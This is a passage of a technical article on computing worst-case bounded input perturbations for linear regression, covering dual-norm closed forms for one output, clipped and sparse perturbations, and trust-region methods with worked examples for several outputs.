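# Worst-case input perturbations in linear regression: when they can be found exactly and when they cannot

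## The problem, and why published statements about it seem to conflict

Linear regression predicts a quantity as a weighted sum of input numbers. A model of house prices, for instance, multiplies the floor area by one weight and the age of the building by another, and adds the results. In vector notation, the input is x, the weights are w and the prediction is wᵀx. The residual r = wᵀx − t is the prediction minus the true value, or target, t. Training chooses weights that keep the average squared residual small over a set of examples.

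Some models predict several quantities at once, such as the price of a house and its yearly heating cost. Each output has its own list of weights, and these lists form the rows of a weight matrix Θ. The residual r = Θx − t becomes a vector with one entry per output, and the loss is its squared length, ‖r‖². Having several outputs changes the problem below considerably.

The problem concerns an adversary who tampers with the input. The adversary adds a vector δ, the perturbation, to x, and the norm of δ (a measure of its size) must not exceed a limit ε. Interest in such perturbations comes largely from image classifiers, whose answers can change after alterations too slight for a person to notice. Adversarial training is a common defence: it chooses the weights that do best when every training input has suffered the worst perturbation within the limit. For linear regression this gives a minimum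 over a maximum:

min over Θ of (1/n) Σᵢ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of ‖Θ(xᵢ + δᵢ) − tᵢ‖²

The inner maximisation is the maximum inside the sum, taken with the weights fixed. The outer minimisation is the choice of weights. Since Θ(x + δ) − t equals r + Θδ, the inner maximisation for one example makes ‖r + Θδ‖² as large as possible, and this maximum value is the worst-case loss.

With one output and a separate limit for each example, this maximum has an exact formula for every norm. The largest error the adversary can cause is |r| + ε‖w‖*, where ‖w‖* is the dual norm of the weights (defined below). Other publications state that exact solutions are hard to obtain even for linear regression, or that no closed form exists. These statements are mostly compatible, because they concern different numbers of outputs, different norms, or different parts of the min-max problem.

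### Norm balls and dual norms

The perturbations within the limit form a norm ball, whose shape depends on how one measures size. The Euclidean norm (p = 2) is ordinary length. Its ball is a disc with two inputs and a solid sphere with three, so the adversary can go equally far in every direction. The maximum norm (p = ∞) is the largest absolute entry of δ. Its ball is a square or a cube with sides parallel to the axes, so each input feature can change by up to ε independently of the others. The p = 1 norm is the sum of the absolute entries, so the adversary can apply a total change of up to ε to one feature or divide it among several. Its ball is a diamond with corners on the axes, or an octahedron in three dimensions.

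All three balls extend the same distance along the axes but different distances along the diagonals, and the difference grows with the number of inputs. An image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, so a corner of the cube is √784 = 28 times as far from the centre as the surface of the Euclidean ball with the same ε.

The dual norm ‖w‖* measures how much a perturbation of limited size can change a sum weighted by w. It is the largest value of wᵀδ over all δ of norm at most one. Take w = (3, 4). Under a Euclidean limit, the best δ points along w, so δ = (0.6, 0.8) and the dual norm is 5. Under the maximum norm, both features can move by a full unit, so δ = (1, 1) and the dual norm is 7. Under the 1-norm, the best δ changes only the feature with the larger weight, so δ = (0, 1) and the dual norm is 4. In general, the Euclidean norm is its own dual,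 and the 1-norm and the maximum norm are duals of each other.

### The claim of 2015

Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, proposed a way of training neural networks against perturbations. For the inner maximisation, their method replaces the loss with its first-order approximation at the unperturbed input. They say that doing without this approximation is "not easy to achieve", even for linear regression. They write the linear regression problem as maximising ‖t − Θ(x + ε)‖ over all ε of p-norm at most σ, where ε is the perturbation δ and σ is the limit. They leave the norm unsquared, but the same perturbation maximises a norm and its square.

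Θ is a weight matrix here, so the model may have several outputs, and the passage does not treat the single-output case separately. It also gives little argument that the problem is hard. Lyu and colleagues observe that the task is to maximise a convex function, which they call non-trivial. They add that the first-order approximation would make the outer minimisation non-convex, although Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training*, note that adversarial training of linear models has a convex formulation. From their two observations, Lyu and colleagues conclude that an exact solution "appears to be hard" to obtain. The passage does not prove hardness or distinguish between values of p.

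### Later statements

Maurya, Barik and Honorio (2022) gave a closed form for the worst perturbation in linear regression under any norm in *A Novel Plug-and-Play Approach for Adversarially Robust Generalization*. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023) proved a matching formula for the worst-case loss in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, and pointed out that it removes the inner maximization problem. *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression* (2020) already contained the Euclidean case. The formula is now a routine starting point. Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026) obtain it by what they call "a simple dual norm argument" in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*.

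Other papers describe the problem differently. In *Adversarial Tradeoffs in Robust State Estimation*, Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2021) state that their robust estimation problem has no closed form because of the inner maximisation, but then present an efficient algorithm for that maximisation. *On Generation of Adversarial Examples using Convex Programming* (2018) calls maximising convex functions very difficult in general, yet reports a closed form for an attack on regression when the perturbation's Euclidean norm is limited. Differences in how the problems are set up explain most of these apparent conflicts.

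| Work | Outputs | Limit on the perturbation | Object of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues | several allowed | any p-norm | worst perturbation, then training |
| *On Generation of Adversarial Examples using Convex Programming* | several allowed | Euclidean, for the closed form | largest change of the output; the target plays no part |
| Zhang and colleagues | several | Euclidean | algorithm for the worst perturbation; no formula for the robust estimator |
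| Maurya and colleagues | one | any norm | worst perturbation |
| Ribeiro and colleagues | one | any norm | worst-case loss |

The difficulty of finding the worst perturbation depends on the number of outputs. With one output, wᵀδ is a single number, so the adversary only has to make it as large as possible and give it the same sign as the residual. With several outputs, Θδ is a vector, and the perturbation that does the most damage to one output may have little effect on another. Suppose a model has two inputs and two outputs, where the first output is twice the first input and the second output equals the second input. Let the residual be (0, 1) and the limit be 1 in the Euclidean norm. Perturbing only the first input gives a loss of up to 2² + 1² = 5, and perturbing only the second gives up to 2² = 4. The worst perturbation changes both, with δ roughly (0.94, 0.33) and a loss of about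 5.33. It follows neither the direction of the strongest weight nor that of the residual, and no dual norm of a single weight vector produces it. The formula of Maurya and colleagues, whose targets are single real numbers, therefore leaves the matrix problem of 2015 open.

Zhang and colleagues study Kalman filtering, the estimation of a moving system's state from noisy measurements. The estimate is a matrix L times the stacked measurements, so the error has the same form as in regression, with L in place of Θ. They say that no closed form exists for the robust estimation problem, which includes the choice of L, or for the expected worst-case loss. They add that even scalar regression leads to a recursive characterisation, and cite the 2020 work on precise tradeoffs. This remark concerns the robust estimation problem as a whole, so it does not contradict the 2020 work's closed form for the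 inner maximum, which holds for fixed weights and does not give a formula for the best ones.

The 2018 attack instead maximises the distance between the model's outputs on the clean and perturbed inputs, without using the target. For a linear model, this means maximising ‖Θδ‖, which is the regression problem with a residual of zero. If the Euclidean norm of δ is limited, the worst perturbation lies in the direction that Θ stretches most, which standard matrix decompositions can find. When the residual is not zero, this direction need not be the worst, as the example with two outputs shows.

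### A convex loss and a non-convex problem

Explanations of the difficulty often mention non-convexity. In linear regression, this arises because the adversary maximises a loss that is convex in the perturbation δ, and maximising a convex function is in general a non-convex problem. The loss is convex in δ because it is the squared length of r + Θδ, which is linear in δ apart from a constant, and the squared length of such an expression curves upwards or stays flat in every direction. Lyu and colleagues attribute the difficulty of the general min-max problem to its "non-convex nature with respect to" the perturbation and the parameters, but that description covers neural networks, whose loss may itself be non-convex in the input. The linear regression loss is not convex in the weights and perturbation taken together. For example, (wδ)² is zero at w = 1, δ = 0 and at w = 0, δ = 1, but positive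 halfway between them. This does not affect the inner maximisation, which varies only δ.

A parabola shows why maximising the loss is harder than minimising it. With one input, one output, a weight of 1 and a residual of 1, the loss is (1 + δ)², and a limit of 2 allows any perturbation δ from −2 to 2. Moving downhill from any starting point leads to the minimum at δ = −1. Moving uphill can lead to either end of the interval, because both ends are local maxima, but the loss is only 1 at the left end and 9 at the right. A procedure that starts at δ = −1.5 and always moves uphill stops at the left end, and checking nearby points would not reveal the higher loss at the right end.

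Each end is a local maximum here because the bottom of the parabola lies inside the interval. With a limit of 0.5, the loss would rise from left to right across the interval, and only the right end would be a local maximum. In either case the largest loss is at an end, so with a single input it can be found by comparing the losses at the two ends.

More generally, a continuous convex function on a closed and bounded convex set reaches its maximum at some extreme point, meaning a point that does not lie strictly between two other points of the set. The extreme points of a square, for example, are its corners. The lecture notes *Solutions of linear programs* give a short proof. Every point of the set is a weighted average of extreme points. By convexity, the function's value at that point is at most the same weighted average of its values at those extreme points, and an average cannot exceed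 the largest value in it.

So the adversary can search only the extreme points and still find a worst-case perturbation. How much this narrows the search depends on the ball. With d inputs, the 1-norm ball has 2d extreme points, or 1,568 for an MNIST image. The maximum-norm ball is a cube with 2ᵈ corners, about 10²³⁶ for the same image. On the Euclidean ball, every one of the infinitely many surface points is extreme. But a large number of candidates does not by itself make a problem hard. With one output and the maximum norm, the signs of the weights and of the residual directly determine a best corner, so the adversary does not need to check the others.

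### Formula, algorithm, hardness

Much of the apparent conflict comes from treating three questions as one: whether the inner maximisation has a formula, whether a fast algorithm solves it exactly, and whether it is NP-hard.

A closed form is a finite formula in the data that needs no search, iteration or root-finding. If search were allowed, "compute the loss at all 2ᵈ corners and take the largest" would count as a closed form, even though it is useless for an image.

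An exact algorithm finds the global maximum to any wanted precision, whether or not a formula exists. The procedure of Zhang and colleagues is an exact algorithm but not a closed form, because after decomposing the matrix it may have to find the root of a single equation by repeated approximation. This makes little difference in practice, so we can infer very little about whether the answer can be computed from the lack of a formula. An algorithm counts as fast, in the usual theoretical sense, if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size (polynomial time).

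NP-hardness is a much stronger negative result. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proof of a "yes" answer, and an NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in that class. It has no polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Showing that a problem maximises a convex function does not prove it NP-hard, since the one-output problem also does this and has a formula. Some related problems have been proved NP-hard. *Computational complexity of norm-maximization* shows that maximising a p-norm is NP-hard even over parallelotopes (slanted boxes) centred at the origin. An invertible weight matrix turns the cube of allowed perturbations into such a box.

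Even then, hardness describes how the work grows as the problems in a family get larger, and small ones can still be solved exactly. With ten inputs, the cube has 1,024 corners, and a computer can check them all almost instantly.

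## One output has an exact formula for every norm

With one output, a perturbation δ affects the loss only by shifting the prediction by wᵀδ. The adversary therefore needs to know just which shifts are possible and which is worst.

By the definition of the dual norm, a perturbation of norm at most ε shifts the prediction by at most ε‖w‖* in either direction. Some δ in the ball gives a shift of exactly ε‖w‖*, because the ball is closed and bounded. Multiplying this δ by any number from −1 to 1 keeps it in the ball, so the possible shifts fill the interval from −ε‖w‖* to ε‖w‖*.

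Over this interval the loss is a parabola in the shift, so it is largest at one of the two ends. The loss at the right end exceeds the loss at the left end by 4rε‖w‖*. The right end is therefore worse when r is positive and the left end when r is negative. Either way, the shift has the same sign as the residual and adds to the error:

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of (r + wᵀδ)² = (|r| + ε‖w‖*)²

The argument holds for any norm, but the result is only as explicit as the dual norm in it. For a p-norm, the dual is the q-norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1, which is a simple formula in the weights. Weighted norms also give simple formulas. For example, if the features have different units, such as square metres and years, the adversary may have a separate limit εᵢ for each feature, and the largest shift is then the sum of the εᵢ|wᵢ|. If the input is an image treated as a matrix, the limit may instead apply to the largest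 singular value of the perturbation (the most by which that matrix can stretch a vector). The dual norm is then the sum of the singular values of the weights, arranged as a matrix of the same shape. A computer finds these by iteration, so this case has an exact algorithm but not a closed form in the strict sense used here.

### The perturbation that attains the maximum

Let v be a vector of norm one with wᵀv = ‖w‖*. A worst perturbation is then δ = ε sign(r) v, and only v depends on the norm:

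- For p = 2, v = w/‖w‖₂, so the perturbation points along the weights or directly against them.
- For p = ∞, each entry of v is the sign of the corresponding weight, and every feature moves by the full ε.
- For p = 1, v has a single non-zero entry, at the weight of largest absolute value, and that entry is the sign of the weight.
- For p strictly between 1 and ∞, entry i of v is sign(wᵢ)(|wᵢ|/‖w‖_q)^(q−1). Larger weights get larger changes, and the imbalance grows as p approaches 1.

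Maurya and colleagues cover all of these cases with one rule, which takes v from the subdifferential of the dual norm at w, the set of its subgradients there. A subgradient is the slope of a flat surface that touches the graph of a convex function from below. The gradient is the only subgradient where the function is smooth, but there are many where it has a kink. For the dual norm, the subgradients at w are exactly the vectors v with ‖v‖ ≤ 1 and wᵀv = ‖w‖*. One line of their proof swaps the norm and its dual, but the theorem states them correctly.

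Kinks occur where the adversary has more than one optimal perturbation. Under the maximum norm, a feature with zero weight can move by any amount up to ε without affecting the loss. Under the 1-norm, if two weights tie for the largest absolute value, the adversary can change either feature by ε or split ε between them.

A different tie occurs when r = 0. Both ends of the interval then give the same loss, ε²‖w‖*², so δ = εv and δ = −εv are both optimal. The formula for the worst-case loss still holds. However, the gradient of the loss with respect to δ is zero at the unperturbed input, which causes problems for some approximations discussed later.

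### A model with three features

Take w = (3, −1, 2), r = 0.5 and ε = 0.1. The unperturbed loss is 0.25.

| Norm of the perturbation | Dual norm of w | Worst perturbation | Range of the perturbed residual | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1 | 3 | (0.1, 0, 0) | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.64 |
| p = 2 | √14 ≈ 3.742 | (0.080, −0.027, 0.053) | 0.126 to 0.874 | about 0.764 |
| p = ∞ | 6 | (0.1, −0.1, 0.1) | −0.1 to 1.1 | 1.21 |

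Lowering the second feature raises the prediction because its weight is negative. If the residual were −0.5, the losses would be the same and all the perturbations would change sign.

The range of residuals contains zero only under the maximum norm. As in the earlier parabola example, the left end of that range is a second local maximum. Its loss is only 0.01.

### Other losses that depend on one prediction

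The squared loss entered the argument only through its convexity. Ribeiro and colleagues prove the general version for any convex loss L of a single prediction:

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(wᵀx + wᵀδ) = the larger of L(wᵀx + ε‖w‖*) and L(wᵀx − ε‖w‖*)

Their theorem also requires lower semicontinuity, a continuity condition that every finite convex function of one number satisfies. The interval argument proves the result directly, whereas their proof writes the convex loss as the upper envelope of a family of straight lines. For a line of slope u, the worst-case perturbation adds ε|u|‖w‖* to the value. Because the order of two maximisations does not matter, they maximise over the perturbation first and then over the lines, which gives back the original loss at the two shifted predictions. They add that the result holds in infinite-dimensional spaces, where the input could be a continuous signal.

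For the absolute loss |r|, the worst case is |r| + ε‖w‖*. Replacing |r| with this value also gives the worst case for any other loss that depends only on the size of the error and grows with it. With an asymmetric loss, the adversary may have to compare the losses at both ends of the range of possible residuals. In the three-feature example with the maximum norm, the perturbed residual can reach 1.1 or −0.1. If the loss is 1 per unit of overestimate and 20 per unit of underestimate, the losses at these ends are 1.1 and 2, so the worst perturbation pushes the residual in the direction opposite to its sign.

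In binary classification, the label y is −1 or 1 and the model predicts the sign of wᵀx. The margin m = y wᵀx is positive when the prediction is correct. The usual losses fall as the margin grows, so the adversary uses the perturbation −εyv, which lowers the margin as far as possible, to m − ε‖w‖*. The logistic loss log(1 + e^(−m)) becomes log(1 + e^(−m + ε‖w‖*)), and the hinge loss max(0, 1 − m) becomes max(0, 1 − m + ε‖w‖*). In their paper on training algorithms, Ribeiro and colleagues give the squared hinge loss as another example.

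With the weights above, a margin of 0.5 and a maximum-norm limit of 0.1, the lowest margin is −0.1, so the adversary can change the predicted class. The logistic loss rises from about 0.474 to 0.744 and the hinge loss from 0.5 to 1.1. Under the Euclidean norm with the same limit, the lowest margin is 0.126 and the prediction stays correct. As Maurya and colleagues point out, an example whose margin stays at or above 1 after the worst perturbation contributes no hinge loss.

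A convex loss peaks at an end of the interval. So does a loss that only rises, or only falls, with the prediction, even if it is not convex. The zero-one loss, which counts mistakes, is an example.

The rule fails when the loss peaks inside the interval, which can happen in one of the 2023 paper's applications. Ribeiro and colleagues apply their theorem to principal component analysis, which compresses data by projecting them onto a few directions. For a single direction p, the loss is −(xᵀp)², which is concave, so the theorem does not apply. Their formula, −(|xᵀp| − ε‖p‖*)², is correct when |xᵀp| is at least ε‖p‖*. When |xᵀp| is smaller, the adversary can make the projection exactly zero, so the true maximum is 0. With |xᵀp| = 0.1 and ε‖p‖* = 0.3, for example, the formula gives −0.04 instead.

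### Who proved which version

The classification version came first. Ribeiro and colleagues trace it to *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2015). Lyu and colleagues called the linear regression problem hard that same year. Ribeiro and colleagues also cite a 2019 paper by Yin, Kannan and Bartlett on linear classifiers under the maximum norm.

According to the same account, linear models helped to refute the idea that deep networks are vulnerable because they are non-linear. The dual norm shows how a linear model can be vulnerable too. If a linear model of MNIST images has 784 weights, all with absolute value 0.05, and each pixel can change by up to 0.1, then each pixel can shift the prediction by at most 0.005, but all of them together can shift it by 3.92.

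Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani proved the Euclidean case for regression in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*. They treat the inner maximisation as a trust-region subproblem, which means optimising a quadratic function over a Euclidean ball. The optimality conditions involve a multiplier λ, which here equals ‖w‖₂² + |r|‖w‖₂/ε, and require δ to lie along w with length ε. Their derivation divides by |r|, so it leaves out the tie at r = 0, which Maurya and colleagues treat separately. Trust-region methods are more than the one-output problem needs, but they also work with several outputs, where the interval argument fails.

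In *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (2022), Ribeiro, Zachariah and Schön state the formula for every p from 1 to ∞. They take the proof from earlier work by Ribeiro and Schön, who used Hölder's inequality, |wᵀδ| ≤ ‖w‖_q‖δ‖_p, and constructed a perturbation that makes it an equality. They describe two other versions as slightly less general: a Euclidean result by Javanmard and co-authors, and one by Xing, Song and Cheng for Gaussian data. The formula needs no assumption about the data, since it holds for each example separately. Ribeiro and colleagues extended it to arbitrary norms and convex losses in their 2023 paper.

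Maurya and colleagues had already covered arbitrary norms for the squared, logistic and hinge losses. They credit the Euclidean regression result to *Robust regression and lasso* (2008) by Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, but the theorem that Ribeiro and colleagues quote from that paper limits the change to each feature across the whole data set, which is a different problem from limiting the change to each example. Maurya and colleagues list no earlier result for the hinge loss, but Ribeiro and colleagues say their own classification formula generalises a 2009 theorem by Xu, Caramanis and Mannor on support vector machines, which are classifiers trained with the hinge loss.

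### Clipped inputs

Real inputs often have a valid range. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the adversary cannot make a white pixel brighter, so the allowed perturbations no longer form a norm ball. The argument then needs only a small change. Let a and b be the smallest and largest values of wᵀδ over the allowed perturbations. The worst-case loss is the larger of (r + a)² and (r + b)². In a norm ball, a = −b, so the sign of r determines which is larger. In general, the adversary has to compute both squares.

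When each feature has its own range, from lᵢ to uᵢ, the allowed perturbations form a box, and each feature contributes independently. Setting δᵢ to uᵢ where the weight is positive and to lᵢ where it is negative gives b, and the opposite choices give a. For pixels with a limit of ε, lᵢ is the larger of −ε and −xᵢ, and uᵢ is the smaller of ε and 1 − xᵢ.

In the earlier three-feature model, with the valid range 0 to 1, the input x = (1, 0, 1) and ε = 0.1, the prediction is already as high as any valid input can make it, so the possible shifts run from −0.6 to 0. With r = 0.5, the adversary's best choice is to leave the input unchanged, and the worst-case loss is 0.25. The unclipped formula would give 1.21. With r = 0.2, the worst perturbation shifts the prediction in the direction opposite to the residual's sign, which takes the residual to −0.4 and raises the loss from 0.04 to 0.16. The unclipped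 formula always gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss, because clipping only removes possible perturbations.

The adversary may have to keep each feature within a valid range and also limit the norm of the whole perturbation. Under the 1-norm, the adversary changes the feature with the largest absolute weight until it reaches its bound, then moves to the next largest, and continues until the total is used up. If the input is (0.95, 0.4, 0.3), the first feature can rise by only 0.05. The remaining 0.05 goes to the third feature, for a total shift of 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.25 instead of 0.3. Under the Euclidean norm, the best δ is a multiple of w with each entry cut off at its bound. Sorting the points at which entries reach their bounds gives the right multiple in finitely many steps.

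### Limits on the number of changed features

An adversary may also be limited to changing at most k features. The number of non-zero entries in δ is not a norm, because doubling δ leaves it unchanged. This limit alone does not bound the loss, because the adversary can make the loss arbitrarily large by changing one feature with a non-zero weight by a large enough amount. The problem becomes meaningful once the size of each change is also limited.

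If each of the k changes can be at most ε, the adversary changes the k features whose weights have the largest absolute values, and the largest shift is ε times the sum of those absolute values. In the three-feature example, the worst-case loss is 0.64 for k = 1, 1.00 for k = 2 and 1.21 for k = 3. The allowed set is not convex, since the average of two perturbations that change different features may change too many. This does not affect the worst case, because the largest value of a linear function over a set stays the same when we add all the weighted averages of its points. The sparse adversary can therefore cause the same largest shift as one who may change every feature but must keep the maximum norm of δ at most ε and its 1-norm at most kε.

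Suppose instead that the adversary can set k pixels to any valid value. The pixels with the largest weights may no longer be the best choice, because the possible shift also depends on how far each pixel is from the end of its range. With w = (3, −1, 2), x = (0.9, 0.4, 0.3) and k = 1, the largest upward shift comes from raising the third pixel to 1, which adds 1.4. The largest downward shift comes from lowering the first pixel to 0, which subtracts 2.7. For r = 0.5, the losses are 1.9² = 3.61 and 2.2² = 4.84, so the adversary lowers the first pixel. For larger k, adding the k largest upward shifts gives b, and adding the k largest downward shifts gives a.

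A small change to this last rule makes even the one-output problem hard. Suppose each feature i has a number cᵢ, and the adversary may alter any set of features whose cᵢ add up to no more than a fixed limit. Choosing which features to alter is then the knapsack problem (packing the most valuable items without exceeding a weight limit), which is NP-hard. With one output, the task still reduces to finding the smallest and largest values of wᵀδ, but this is hard for some sets of allowed perturbations.

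## Several outputs with a Euclidean limit need an algorithm but remain exactly solvable

With several outputs, the adversary must choose a direction for Θδ as well as a size. Expanding the loss shows two effects that pull in different directions:

‖r + Θδ‖² = ‖r‖² + 2(Θᵀr)ᵀδ + ‖Θδ‖²

The middle term grows when the perturbation pushes the outputs further along their existing residual. Under a Euclidean limit, it is largest when δ points along Θᵀr. The last term does not depend on the residual and is largest when δ points in the input direction that Θ stretches most. Both directions lie along w when there is one output, but they usually differ when there are several, and the worst perturbation is then a compromise between them.

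Take the earlier two-output model, with weight matrix Θ = diag(2, 1). Let r = (1, 1) and ε = 1, so the unperturbed loss is 2. The middle term is largest at δ = (0.894, 0.447) and the last term at δ = (1, 0). The worst perturbation lies between them, at about (0.980, 0.198), and raises the loss to about 10.20.

Geometrically, Θδ fills an ellipse with half-axes 2 and 1 as δ ranges over the unit disc. Since ‖r + Θδ‖ is the distance from Θδ to −r, the adversary seeks the point of the ellipse farthest from −r = (−1, −1).

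### Dividing the limit among independent directions

The singular value decomposition splits this problem into one-output problems. It supplies perpendicular input directions v₁, v₂, … and perpendicular output directions u₁, u₂, …, all of length one, such that Θ turns vᵢ into sᵢuᵢ. The numbers s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … ≥ 0 are the singular values, and s₁ is the most by which Θ can stretch a vector. Write cᵢ = uᵢᵀr for the part of the residual along uᵢ, and zᵢ = vᵢᵀδ for the part of the perturbation along vᵢ. Then

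‖r + Θδ‖² = Σᵢ (cᵢ + sᵢzᵢ)², with Σᵢ zᵢ² ≤ ε²

(Any output directions left over have sᵢ = 0, and the adversary cannot affect them.)

Each term is the loss of a one-output model with weight sᵢ and residual cᵢ, so zᵢ should have the same sign as cᵢ. The adversary then only has to decide how to divide the limit. If yᵢ = zᵢ² is the share of ε² that goes to direction i, this direction contributes

cᵢ² + 2sᵢ|cᵢ|√yᵢ + sᵢ²yᵢ

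The contribution is concave in yᵢ because the square-root term is concave and the rest is linear. The only constraints are that the shares are non-negative and add up to at most ε². The adversary's problem is non-convex in δ, but in terms of the shares it means maximising a concave function under linear constraints, so any local maximum is global.

At the best division, the adversary cannot gain by moving a little of the limit from one direction to another. Every direction in use must therefore give the same extra loss per unit of yᵢ. Call this common rate λ. For direction i the rate is sᵢ² + sᵢ|cᵢ|/√yᵢ, and setting it equal to λ gives

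zᵢ = sᵢcᵢ/(λ − sᵢ²)

Since the squares of the zᵢ must add up to ε², λ solves an equation in one variable:

Σᵢ sᵢ²cᵢ²/(λ − sᵢ²)² = ε²

If c₁ is not zero, the left side strictly decreases from infinity to zero as λ rises from s₁², so the equation has exactly one solution above s₁². With one output, that solution is λ = ‖w‖₂² + |r|‖w‖₂/ε, the multiplier from the Euclidean formula.

### Conditions that identify the global maximum

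The same result follows in vector notation, without the decomposition. A worst perturbation satisfies three conditions:

(λI − ΘᵀΘ)δ = Θᵀr, λ ≥ s₁², ‖δ‖ = ε

The equation on the left comes from the method of Lagrange multipliers, which sets the gradient of ‖r + Θδ‖² − λ(‖δ‖² − ε²) to zero. The perturbation has length exactly ε because a convex function that reaches its maximum in the interior of a ball must be constant on the whole ball, and the loss is not constant unless Θ is zero.

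The condition λ ≥ s₁² separates the global maximum from the other points where the gradient vanishes. Suppose δ satisfies the equation and has length ε, and let δ′ be any other perturbation of length ε. Subtracting the two losses and using the equation gives

loss(δ) − loss(δ′) = (δ′ − δ)ᵀ(λI − ΘᵀΘ)(δ′ − δ)

If λ ≥ s₁², the right side is never negative, so no δ′ does more damage than δ. If λ < s₁², the adversary can choose δ′ so that δ′ − δ lies almost along v₁. The right side is then negative, so δ′ does more damage than δ.

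The conditions are therefore necessary and sufficient. Moré and Sorensen, in *Computing a Trust Region Step* (1981), stress this point for the equivalent minimisation problem. In most non-convex problems, conditions on the derivatives at a point can at best confirm a local maximum.

### Why there is no duality gap

Duality replaces the limit with a penalty. The adversary may choose a perturbation δ of any size, but now maximizes the loss minus λ(‖δ‖² − ε²), for some fixed λ ≥ 0. When δ is within the limit, the subtracted term is zero or negative, so this objective is at least as large as the loss. Its maximum over all δ is therefore an upper bound on the worst-case loss, whatever the value of λ.

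If λ < s₁², the bound is infinite, because a long perturbation along v₁ adds more loss than it costs. If λ > s₁², the bound is

g(λ) = λε² + Σᵢ λcᵢ²/(λ − sᵢ²)

The dual problem is to find the multiplier that gives the lowest bound. The duality gap, which is the difference between this lowest bound and the true maximum, is zero here, although it is often positive in non-convex problems. The slope of g is ε² minus the squared length of the adversary's best perturbation at a given multiplier, so the bound is lowest where this perturbation has length exactly ε. The penalty term is then zero, and the bound equals the loss from this perturbation, which is allowed. In the example, g(5) = 11.25, g(8) ≈ 11.14 and g(6.041) ≈ 10.20.

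Wang (2014), in *Strong Duality for Generalized Trust Region Subproblem*, attributes the absence of a gap in problems with a single quadratic inequality to a result known as the S-lemma. Applied to regression, the S-lemma says that a number M bounds the loss over the whole ball exactly when some t ≥ 0 satisfies

M − ‖r + Θδ‖² ≥ t(ε² − ‖δ‖²) for every δ, inside the ball or outside it

The smallest such M is the optimal value of the dual problem. The S-lemma requires a point strictly inside the ball, and δ = 0 is one.

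Jeyakumar and Li (2013), in *Trust–Region Problems with Linear Inequality Constraints*, note that the problem over a ball has strong duality (no gap) and an exact semidefinite relaxation, but that neither holds in general once linear constraints are added. Clipping pixel values to a valid range adds such constraints. It changed the calculation only slightly with one output, but with several outputs and a Euclidean limit, it can remove the guarantee that the dual bound is exact.

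### The trust-region subproblem

Numerical analysts knew this problem long before anyone studied adversarial training. Trust-region methods minimise a function by repeatedly approximating it with a quadratic and minimising that quadratic over a ball where the approximation is accurate enough. Each of these minimisations is called a trust-region subproblem. The quadratic may curve downwards in some directions, so the inner maximisation becomes a trust-region subproblem when the sign of the regression loss is reversed.

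*Quadratic on a Sphere* traces the study of quadratic functions on a sphere to Forsythe and Golub in 1965, with simplifications and extensions by Spjøtvoll in 1972 and Gander in 1981. The title of Forsythe and Golub's report, *Maximizing a second-degree polynomial on the unit sphere*, describes the adversary's task. Burrows (1966) studied the same problem in *Maximization of a second-degree polynomial on the unit sphere*. In the optimisation literature, Moré and Sorensen list earlier algorithms, starting with Goldfeld, Quandt and Trotter in 1966. Moré and Sorensen's own method guarantees a nearly optimal solution in a finite number of steps. When Lyu and colleagues called the problem hard in 2015, a reliable algorithm for the p = 2 case had existed for more than thirty years.

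Forsythe (1969), in *The Maximum and Minimum of a Positive Definite Quadratic Polynomial*, proved that the maximum of such a polynomial on a sphere is a convex function of the radius. The same holds for the regression loss because the loss is convex in the limit ε along any fixed direction, and the maximum of convex functions is convex. Doubling the limit therefore at least doubles the maximum increase in loss.

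### The example in full

For Θ = diag(2, 1), the singular directions are the coordinate axes, so s₁ = 2, s₂ = 1 and c₁ = c₂ = 1. With ε = 1 the equation for λ is

4/(λ − 4)² + 1/(λ − 1)² = 1

At λ = 6 the left side is 1.04, which is slightly too large. The solution is λ ≈ 6.041. The entries of the perturbation are then 2/(λ − 4) ≈ 0.980 and 1/(λ − 1) ≈ 0.198, and the perturbed residual is about (2.960, 1.198). Its squared length is 8.763 + 1.436 ≈ 10.20.

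The first input receives about 96% of the squared limit, although both outputs start with the same residual. λ also determines how much a slightly larger limit increases the worst-case loss. Raising ε² from 1 to 1.01 increases it by about 0.06.

### The degenerate case

The equation for λ may have no solution above s₁² if the residual has no component along u₁. With the same weights and limit, and r = (0, 1) as when this model first appeared, the term with λ − 4 disappears. This leaves 1/(λ − 1)² = 1, so λ is 2 or 0, and both values violate λ ≥ 4. The value λ = 2 gives δ = (0, 1), with a loss of 4, and λ = 0 gives δ = (0, −1), which reduces the loss to zero.

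Perturbing the first input adds 4 to the loss per unit of squared limit, however much of the limit the adversary has already used there. Perturbing the second input adds 1 + 1/√y₂ per unit, which starts much higher but falls as y₂ grows. The adversary should therefore perturb the second input until its rate drops to 4, at δ₂ = 1/3, and use the rest of the limit on the first input. This gives λ = 4 and δ₁ = ±√(1 − 1/9) ≈ ±0.943. The loss is 32/9 + 16/9 = 16/3 for either sign of δ₁, because the first output has no residual.

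How much remains for the first input depends on the limit:

| Limit ε | λ | Worst perturbation | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6 | (0, 0.2) | 1.44 |
| 1/3 | 4 | (0, 0.333) | 1.78 |
| 0.5 | 4 | (±0.373, 0.333) | 2.33 |
| 1 | 4 | (±0.943, 0.333) | 5.33 |

For ε up to 1/3, the adversary's best perturbation is along the residual. As ε grows beyond 1/3, the adversary uses all of the increase to perturb the first input.

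In general, the degenerate case requires cᵢ = 0 for every direction whose singular value equals s₁, and a limit large enough to leave something over after the other directions have reached the rate s₁². The worst perturbation is then

δ = Σ sᵢcᵢvᵢ/(s₁² − sᵢ²) + αv

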